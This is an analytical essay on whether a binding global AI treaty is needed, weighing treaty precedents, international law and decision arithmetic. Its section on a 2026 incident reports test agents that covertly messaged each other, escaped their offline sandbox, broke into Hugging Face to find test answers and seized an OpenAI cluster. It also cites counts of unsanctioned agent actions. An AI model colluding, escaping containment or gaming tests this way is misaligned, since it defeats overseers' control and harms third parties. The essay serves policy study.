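The designers would have to decide how many members must agree to a shutdown. Suppose five states hold keys and each has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly wanting to halt the others, perhaps during a trade dispute. If any one state can order a shutdown, the chance of a wrongful one is 23 percent a year. If three must agree, and their decisions are independent, it falls to about 0.1 percent. But a violator then needs fewer allies to block a justified shutdown. If each of the other four states is 90 percent likely to vote for one, the chance that at least three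 do so is 95 percent. If one of the four always sides with the violator, the remaining three must all agree, and the chance drops to 73 percent.

If the United States and China were the only members, either could switch off the other's chips. That would give each a powerful reason to comply, but an equally powerful reason not to join. Hospitals and banks that ran on the same chips might lose them too. Most chips now in use have no lock that would allow a remote shutdown, and a state that had locked chips could try to remove the lock. Finke hopes somebody will build the infrastructure but plans for a treaty without it.

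### What international law allows

Peaceful penalties raise few legal problems. When one party seriously violates a treaty, the others can generally suspend it, and a wronged state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender if the response is proportionate. Neither rule permits force. Members could make the legal position clearer by listing chip cut-offs and shutdowns as penalties in the treaty.

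Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, subject to the veto, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional standard comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who argued after a British raid in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate.

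A foreign training run would rarely meet that standard. It isn't an armed attack, its developer may intend no harm, and the danger could be months away and disputed. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A government that waited until an AI disaster was plainly imminent would have a better legal case but might be too late to prevent the disaster. The legal status of cyberattacks is less clear. Many governments would treat one that wrecked a data centre as a use of force, but they might judge one that quietly corrupted a training run differently.

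A treaty can't create its own exception to the UN Charter's ban on force. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any other agreement that conflicts with it, and a treaty creates no obligations for states that haven't accepted it. The strikes on outsiders in MIRI's draft would therefore need some other justification. Parties could consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent is valid, and a state could try to withdraw it before an attack. Threatening states until they joined would not help either, since international law treats a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force as void.

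Governments sometimes fight wars that most lawyers consider illegal, and the UN Charter would probably not deter a government that expected human extinction. But its allies may refuse bases or intelligence for an unlawful strike, and the target can more easily present itself as the victim. Supporters of a regime therefore have a practical reason to develop penalties that work before anyone considers force.

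### An agreed punishment for cheating

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a penalty that needs no inspectors, sanctions or locks. Countries, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. Manheim expects the superintelligence to impose this penalty. If it broadly shared human values, it would understand treachery, learn how its makers had cheated, and either refuse to reward them or go further and punish them. The declaration would discourage cheating before the system existed, because developers could hardly keep such a widely known principle out of its training data.

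The idea takes few resources and doesn't require everyone to sign. Even a developer that had never accepted the agreement would have to worry about it. Manheim presents the idea as a way to reinforce other rules and shift incentives at least slightly, not as a substitute for a treaty.

The threat is weakest against cheats who expect their AI to obey orders. Manheim accepts that developers might build a system loyal only to them and indifferent to promises, but considers this self-defeating because they could not trust it. But a state that breaks a treaty to gain power will want an AI that follows its instructions, and may distrust one that judges its makers. The threat therefore has most influence on developers who already want their AI to have a conscience, and they are probably not the ones most likely to cheat.

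## What earlier treaties show

Researchers have measured what some treaties on subjects other than AI achieved. Their findings help show whether binding and enforceable rules have succeeded where looser ones failed, but are easy to misread because states choose which treaties to sign.

### The largest study of treaties

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they found 224 such studies, of which only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and analysed 53 treaties. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, a figure that *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the website Earth.Org, wrongly gives as the number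 analysed.

Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

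This supports including penalties in an AI treaty more than it supports relying on inspections alone. But oversight can mean a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is much weaker than an inspector inside a data centre. Few treaties provide a proper test of inspections. Mauricio Baker counts only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War that required verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. The PNAS study also left out treaties between just two countries, including the American-Soviet arms agreements, which are the closest precedents for a pact between Washington and Beijing.

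Some of the results count against a binding global regime. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could accept them. Effects also looked larger at signing than after ratification or entry into force, although one would expect the opposite if legal obligation changed states' behaviour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow.

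A treaty may have had an effect that studies did not detect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to tell. Changes in how compliance is measured can also hide a treaty's effect. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) argues that human rights monitors have become stricter, so a government that behaves as it did decades ago now gets a worse report. After correcting for this, Fariss finds that countries that ratify human rights treaties tend to respect those rights more.

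The study's strangest result is that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and then ignore them. But the countries that join may also differ from those that don't. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes research that concluded that human rights treaties do not cause abuses, and that governments that commit more abuses are more likely to join. When this is accounted for, treaties on torture and on civil and political rights still had no visible effect, but the convention on discrimination against women had a substantial one, even though it contains no sanctions.

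*Increasing compliance with international pandemic law* (Kavanagh, Wenham and colleagues, 2023) also found mechanisms other than sanctions that had worked in fields such as trade, tobacco control and human rights. It compares them variously to police patrols, fire alarms and community organisers. This conflicts with the PNAS study's finding that only enforcement helps. That finding also does not show that penalties caused the better results, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

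### Why states comply

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally intend to keep their promises. Reassessing the pros and cons of every obligation would take governments too much effort, so officials normally follow the rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. States also help to write the treaties they join, so the terms usually suit them at least partly. On this view, most violations come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or changes that a government could not control. Help, transparency and improved ways to settle disputes should therefore work better than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

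Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove their assumption. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also note that compliance may not solve the problem. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty that set its compute threshold too high could fail in the same way.

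Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who decides rehearsals are useless because an orchestra with 75 percent fewer of them makes no more mistakes than its rivals, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise prefer treaties they can keep. If 60 countries that already planned to cut a pollutant by 10 percent sign a treaty requiring exactly that, compliance will be perfect even though the treaty changed nothing.

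Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. Deep treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Suppose a state that cheats gains *g* once and then loses *L* in each period of punishment. If it values each period at 95 percent of the one before, as they assume, *n* periods of punishment deter it when

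*g* < *L*(0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>).

Two periods of punishment deter a gain of up to about 1.85*L*, and permanent punishment deters a gain of up to 19*L*. In an example where two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

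A treaty that only required AI companies to publish safety frameworks would change little, because most leading companies already publish them. A halt to frontier training would require a drastic change in behavior, so the good record of existing treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a halt.

The selection problem makes treaties' effects hard to measure, but it doesn't prove that treaties have none. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments tended to keep it. Jana von Stein objected that these countries already differed from the others before they accepted the rule. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argued in reply that a treaty can both select reliable members and constrain them, and that selection bias explained little of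 the difference between the two sides' estimates. Individual cases can help because they sometimes show what a government would have done without the treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

Many proposals for governing AI imitate the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

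The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason countries gave up nuclear weapons or plans to build them. Sweden had largely abandoned its plans before it signed. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure, and Taiwan, already a member, ended secret weapons work in 1988 after Washington intervened. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, and inspectors then checked its nuclear material. In South Africa's case, the regime did more to prove restraint to others than to cause it. That proof is still valuable, because a country that can't see its rival's restraint may keep racing.

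Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tended to be those already willing to forgo nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have them. Iraq did join, but it ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers of inspection, but only in countries that agree to them.

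North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA carries out special inspections as well as routine ones, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes. When it requested a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal to negotiate with the United States, but left in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

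The inspectors had detected the violation, but nobody imposed a penalty strong enough to stop the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where political deadlock can prevent action. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until after the nuclear test, 14 years after the inspectors' discovery, whereas an AI regime might have only months to respond.

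### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975, but it gives nobody the power to inspect them. The Soviet Union, a founding member, was its worst known violator. It expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on weapons that used diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

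The United States showed restraint without a treaty when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it had no inspections with which to reassure the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could make the same complaints about data centre inspections, especially since Scher and Thiergart consider most methods for checking AI development immature.

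Even small additions to the convention are hard to agree on. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. States would only have to clarify that the rules require screening, but the paper predicts that they would struggle to agree even on that. Strict limits could be similarly hard to add to an AI convention that starts out loose.

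The Soviet case is good evidence that a binding promise without verification may not restrain a determined great power. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have restrained the Soviet Union, because a state can hide a weapons programme in laboratories that look ordinary.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a binding regime that worked. Every UN member has joined, and *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members, so as more countries joined, staying out meant losing more suppliers and customers. A fund created in 1990 pays poorer members' extra costs of complying.

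The protocol therefore combines the penalties that Downs and colleagues consider necessary with the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors helped pay to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped production in 2000, after both penalties and aid, so the case doesn't fully support either side of the compliance dispute.

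Some countries would have cut their use of CFCs without the Montreal Protocol. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used them, and its government later estimated that deep cuts would be worth the cost even if it acted alone. The treaty probably changed much more in poorer countries that wanted cheap refrigerators. Without its fund and trade measures, some of them might have expanded production while rich countries cut theirs.

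Violations also leave a trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising unexpectedly since about 2012. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### Gene research

Biologists have twice restrained their research without a global treaty. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, with stricter ones for riskier experiments. The American government turned these into guidelines for research it funded, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Berg's group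 had proposed the meeting in its original appeal, so the pause had a planned review from the start, unlike the treaties in which Finke found no conditions for ending the whole agreement.

The restraint on editing human embryos to produce children has lasted longer. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention, forbids heritable changes to the genome, but it binds only about 30 countries, not including the United States or China. Elsewhere, restraint depends on national law and professional disapproval. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

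These cases show that binding global rules are not always necessary for restraint, even when scientists in many countries could do the work. But restraint meant giving up little. The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974, and few parents have a medical need for embryo editing that other methods can't meet. He Jiankui's experiment directly affected only a few children, so one scientist's failure to hold back didn't endanger everyone.

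### Where AI differs

| Case | Commercial value | Speed of change | Who does the work | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Low for weapons, high for civilian power | Years to decades | Mostly governments | Tests and large plants are visible, small enrichment sites less so |
| Biological weapons | Low for weapons, high for related research | Years, now faster | Governments, with methods shared by private laboratories | Very low |
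| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High, but with substitutes | Years | Private manufacturers | High, because the chemicals reach the air |
| Gene research, at the time of restraint | Low | Years | Universities and clinics | Low until somebody publishes or a child is born |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Months | Mostly private companies | Large data centres are visible, but not what they compute |

The main reason to doubt that AI companies will pause their work, as biologists did in 1974, is commercial. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, while an AI company that stopped could lose its customers and investors. Manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals also had a lot to lose, but they could sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, though they could earn more from existing models if a treaty left those in use.

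Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to a global regime than the speed at which the technology changes. Private companies also made the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, and governments carried out that treaty through ordinary national law. But those chemicals changed little from year to year, whereas an AI regime would have to regulate models that did not exist when it was negotiated.

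The poor record of human rights treaties is probably weak evidence about whether an AI treaty would work. As *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains, these treaties lack the reciprocity that makes states comply in many other areas. A government can respond to a broken trade deal by raising its own tariffs, but it gains nothing by abusing its own citizens because another government has abused theirs. Governments could respond to a broken limit on AI by resuming development, if they discovered the breach in time.

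### How long agreement takes

Recent negotiations suggest that a detailed agreement among nearly all states would come too late for AI. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, about three and a half years later, but Science|Business reports that governments still had to settle how to share data and medicines. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had finished this part, which was one of its main purposes.

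*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* calls the pandemic agreement "soft" law, even though it would be a treaty, and notes that most existing tools for monitoring pandemic preparedness are voluntary or rely on governments' own reports. Think Global Health's *Holding Drug Companies Accountable* warns that without enforcement mechanisms the agreement may repeat old inequities. So even after a disaster that killed millions, governments took years to agree on fairly weak obligations. Talks on plastic pollution did worse, collapsing for a second time in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

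Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison to AI. The parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments did not agree to start developing rules until November 2026, and that they left open whether these would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The frontier models of 2013 could barely label photographs, so a similar delay over frontier AI would leave negotiators regulating technology that was long out of use.

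All three negotiations sought agreement among a very large number of states, so they are poor evidence about how fast two governments could move. States can also cooperate quickly after a shock. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by late October a convention requiring governments to notify each other of nuclear accidents was in force. It was a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense, since it required governments to share information but put no limits on their reactors. An agreement to report serious AI incidents could perhaps be as quick. The Montreal Protocol imposed real limits on ozone-depleting chemicals after nine months of formal talks, but scientists had published the first warning about the chemicals 13 years earlier.

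## What would count as evidence that a regime is needed

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could rely on measurements of the chemicals they wanted to control, but nobody can measure the need for an AI regime so directly. Showing that a regime is necessary would require comparing a world that has one with a world that doesn't, and people can observe only one of them. The worst outcome, human extinction, would also leave no one to learn from it.

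Years without a disaster are weaker evidence against the need for a regime than they seem. Suppose someone gives even odds that a regime is necessary, and thinks that if it is, each year without one carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. One safe year should lower their estimate from 50 percent to about 47, and ten safe years should lower it to about 26. This assumes that AI was already capable of causing a catastrophe in those years. If the danger begins at a level of capability that nobody has reached, the safe years before then provide very little evidence about whether a regime is needed.

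A regime that succeeded would also leave doubt about whether it had been needed. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

### What can replace an experiment

Aviation investigators learn a lot from flights that nearly crashed. A near miss with AI can likewise show that a kind of failure is possible and show which precautions didn't stop it. It is much harder to tell how close it came to disaster, because the last precaution may have held by luck.

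Failures that do limited harm are more useful as evidence when people count them. *'Warning shots' for AI* reports two such counts. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a careers advice group that has long ranked loss of control of AI as the world's most pressing problem. Britain's AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three intrusions into real companies, or about one per 47,000 runs. If Anthropic fixed the cause, it would need roughly 141,000 runs without an intrusion to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen, and it would have to count again for each new model.

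How companies and governments behave under smaller agreements is evidence of how well the alternatives to a treaty work. If companies kept voluntary promises even when doing so hurt their business, and governments quickly shared bad news, it would be harder to argue that only binding rules can work. So far, companies have shown more restraint in releasing models than in developing them.

A forecast is stronger evidence if it was made before the event and gives a date. On 1 July 2026 the UN's scientific panel reported that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Within two weeks, agents at OpenAI were violating their instructions on a large scale. The panel's forecast was fairly safe, though, because a lack of guarantees is compatible with almost anything. Amodei made a riskier one in September, when he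 warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in September 2027, but a year without a takeover would not prove the warning wrong, because it assumed no slowdown and concerned what AI could do.

Mathematical models, such as those of AI races, can show which assumptions matter most. They can't show whether the assumptions are true.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

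The most important near miss of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The company gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately and without internet access. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Without direction from any person, they reached the internet, and around 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, where they looked for information about the test.

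The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

The harm was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind, and that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also got into accounts on four other services. Other agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

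OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet without permission.

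OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

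American lawmakers responded within days. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that threatened lives or the economy, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Another would require independent security audits. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries.

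The European Union's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The European Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers failures during testing.

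The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, to the intrusion. The panel gives an ordinary explanation, that people overlooked basic security, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If the second explanation is right, more capable agents may be able to plan around today's safeguards. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

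The panel's position is more cautious than the word "unravelling", which made the news, suggests. According to its own summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it offers options instead of recommendations. The panel did find that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That finding is a good argument for sharing incident reports across borders, but governments could do that without a treaty, and the finding doesn't show that they need to limit development.

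### Repair or luck

People who think national rules and fixes by companies are enough can point to the response to the intrusion. Hugging Face stopped it, and OpenAI accepted expensive delays to fix its systems. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

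Some outside observers also consider the incident an ordinary failure. The security expert Junade Ali said in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* that OpenAI had given a hacking agent indirect access to the internet. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that the panic helped the industry advertise the agents' power. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that talk of rogue agents distracts from managers' decisions. If these observers are right, courts and regulators already know how to deal with much of the problem.

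National governments can also act fast. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) mentions that the U.S. government suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. The senators worry that such unpredictable interventions will push customers towards Chinese models, which would weaken any purely national rule.

However, no national rule prevented the intrusion, and no regulator discovered it. The incident is therefore much better evidence for company repair than for national law. Even the evidence for repair is incomplete, because AISI had a similar failure in its own laboratory.

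Part of the case for luck is that most of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and nobody knows why. The agents were also looking only for test answers, and they attacked a company whose security team was paying attention. 80,000 Hours asks what a similar swarm would do to a bank or a hospital. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents chose Hugging Face expecting to find the answers there. But agents have since turned up in less likely places, including an Australian government healthcare site, so far without significant damage.

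Outsiders also know little about whether the repairs work. Three researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had six days of supervised access to OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had agreed to answer specific questions, not to search for every underlying cause. There is still no independent account of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster.

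If repair was enough, serious incidents should become rarer at companies that made repairs, even as their models improve. November's reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest internal models had been hard to contain fit better with luck as the explanation. The reports aren't decisive, because with better monitoring, companies would also find more problems internally before anyone outside was harmed.

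The intrusion is much better evidence that AI developers need outside supervision than that the supervision has to be global, even if luck prevented something worse. The developer was American, and American law could have required better containment. Foreigners did depend on that law. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, and Germany couldn't have prevented them by regulating German developers. The evidence for a global regime would be stronger if a similar failure came from a developer whose government could not or would not control it.

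### The arithmetic of waiting

Given this uncertainty, many people would rather wait for a clearer warning. Whether that is wise depends on the chance of getting one in time. Let

- *p* be the chance that a regime is necessary,
- *L* the loss if it is necessary and the world does without it,
- *C* the cost of the regime,
- *q* the chance that the regime works, and
- *w* the chance that, if a regime is necessary, a survivable warning comes early enough to act on.

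Acting now costs *C* for certain. The loss still happens if the regime is necessary but fails, so the expected cost is

*C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

Waiting costs nothing if the regime turns out to be unnecessary. If it is necessary and a warning comes, governments pay *C* and run the same risk of failure. If no warning comes, the world loses *L*. The expected cost is

*pw*[*C* + (1 − *q*)*L*] + *p*(1 − *w*)*L*.

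Acting now is better when the first cost is lower than the second. With the *C* terms on the left and the *L* terms on the right, the condition is

*C*(1 − *pw*) < *pL*[*w*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *w*) − (1 − *q*)].

The expression in square brackets simplifies to *q*(1 − *w*), so acting now is better when

*C*(1 − *pw*) < *qp*(1 − *w*)*L*.

The left side is the amount waiting is expected to save. The right side is the expected loss that acting now would prevent but waiting would not. The table uses invented values of *p* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 10.

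| Chance of a timely warning (*w*) | Chance the regime works (*q*) | Expected saving from waiting | Expected loss prevented by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 9.2 | 20 | Act now |
| 95% | 100% | 9.05 | 5 | Wait |
| 80% | 40% | 9.2 | 8 | Wait |

If a regime is sure to work, waiting is the better choice only when *w* is above about 91 percent. That standard is hard to meet because the warning has to come before the disaster, people have to recognise it, and governments have to build the regime in the time left. Even if each of these is 95 percent likely, *w* is only 86 percent. At OpenAI, staff saw the early signs in May, but the company didn't recognise the danger until July.

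The formula assumes that a regime is as likely to work after a warning as before one, and the answer could change if that is wrong. Frightened governments might cooperate better. If the chance of success rose from 40 percent now to 50 percent after a warning, and a timely warning were 80 percent likely, waiting would prevent as much of the loss as acting now. But governments might instead have too little time left to build a regime that works. The formula also leaves out the possibility of trying again later if an attempt now fails.

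It also assumes that *C* is known and modest, and that no false alarm leads governments to build a regime they don't need. Someone who fears that a global authority could become a permanent tyranny will put *C* much higher. If the regime added a 2 percent chance of an outcome as bad as *L*, that alone would raise *C* from 10 to 30. In the first row of the table, waiting would then save 27.6 and become the better choice. But someone who regards extinction as an almost unlimited loss will want to act now unless a timely warning is practically certain.

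Governments can also prepare for a regime without committing to one. In the first row, the total expected cost is 20.8 for waiting and 10 for acting now. If spending 1 on inspection methods and incident reporting raised the chance of a timely warning from 80 to 90 percent, the total for waiting would fall to 11.9. That would achieve most of the saving from acting now.

### What should change people's minds

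Some participants in the debate have said what would count against their position, and the table names them. The other observations in the table follow from each position's reasoning.

| Position | Observation that should weaken it | Could it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence now | Alignment research succeeds for years and experts agree that its methods will work on superintelligence, which is when Scher and colleagues would lift their limits | Only if development is slow or has stopped |
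| Ban superintelligence now | A government that accepts the danger still cheats on a smaller AI agreement, so fear doesn't ensure compliance | Yes, if states sign one soon |
| Binding regime above a threshold | A model passes a critical level before its examiners notice, which favours stopping earlier | Yes, if the model does no irreversible harm |
| Binding regime above a threshold | National regulators stop a dangerous model, and other countries stop similar ones without a treaty | Yes |
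| National law and voluntary cooperation | A government protects a developer whose work endangers other countries | Yes, but perhaps with only months to respond |
| National law and voluntary cooperation | Companies repeat serious failures after regulators have punished them | Yes |
| National lead or deterrence | The leading country uses its lead to go faster instead of more carefully | Yes |
| National lead or deterrence | Autonomous research produces superintelligence within weeks, not the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect | Probably not |
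| A regime would do more harm than good | AI begins to improve itself recursively, which Narayanan said could break the pattern of a normal technology | Perhaps, if the change is gradual |
| A regime would do more harm than good | An international AI inspectorate keeps to narrow powers for decades | No, because states must first decide whether to create one |

The European investigations may soon provide some evidence about whether national and regional laws can be relied on. If the European Commission decides that the research exemption covers both companies' tests, it will have found a gap in the AI Act that European legislators could close. This would be evidence against relying on such laws only if legislators left the gap open, or if companies moved their tests abroad to avoid new rules.

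Several of the observations depend on how fast AI takes over AI research. A sudden change would weaken the case for waiting for a threshold, for deterrence and for treating AI as a normal technology, while a slow one would give examiners and rival states more time. Regular, independently checked figures on how much AI research people still do could therefore settle more of the dispute than another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

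### Signatures, polls and expert alarm

The intrusion alarmed people who disagree about what governments should do. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for stronger federal oversight. Bernie Sanders cited the incident in support of a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) called for every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and stop recursive self-improvement. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which has long supported international rules, but national governments could pass all of these measures themselves.

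Public opinion has a similar limitation. In a YouGov poll in September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but most of them have no special knowledge of whether a treaty would reduce that danger more than national law would.

The number of signatures on a statement depends heavily on what it asks for. The leaders' call published by the President of Finland attracted 22 signatures partly because it asks states only to explore creating an institution. In August more than 100 companies signed a non-binding call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. A treaty with inspectors and penalties would probably attract fewer signatures, even if it were more necessary.

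Expert alarm is better evidence, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an expert is 90 percent likely to raise the alarm if a regime is necessary and 60 percent likely if it isn't. One alarmed expert should then raise the estimated probability that a regime is necessary from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Ten alarmed experts with entirely separate evidence should raise it from 10 percent to more than 86 percent. But if the experts are all reacting to the same account of the same incident, those after the first add little.

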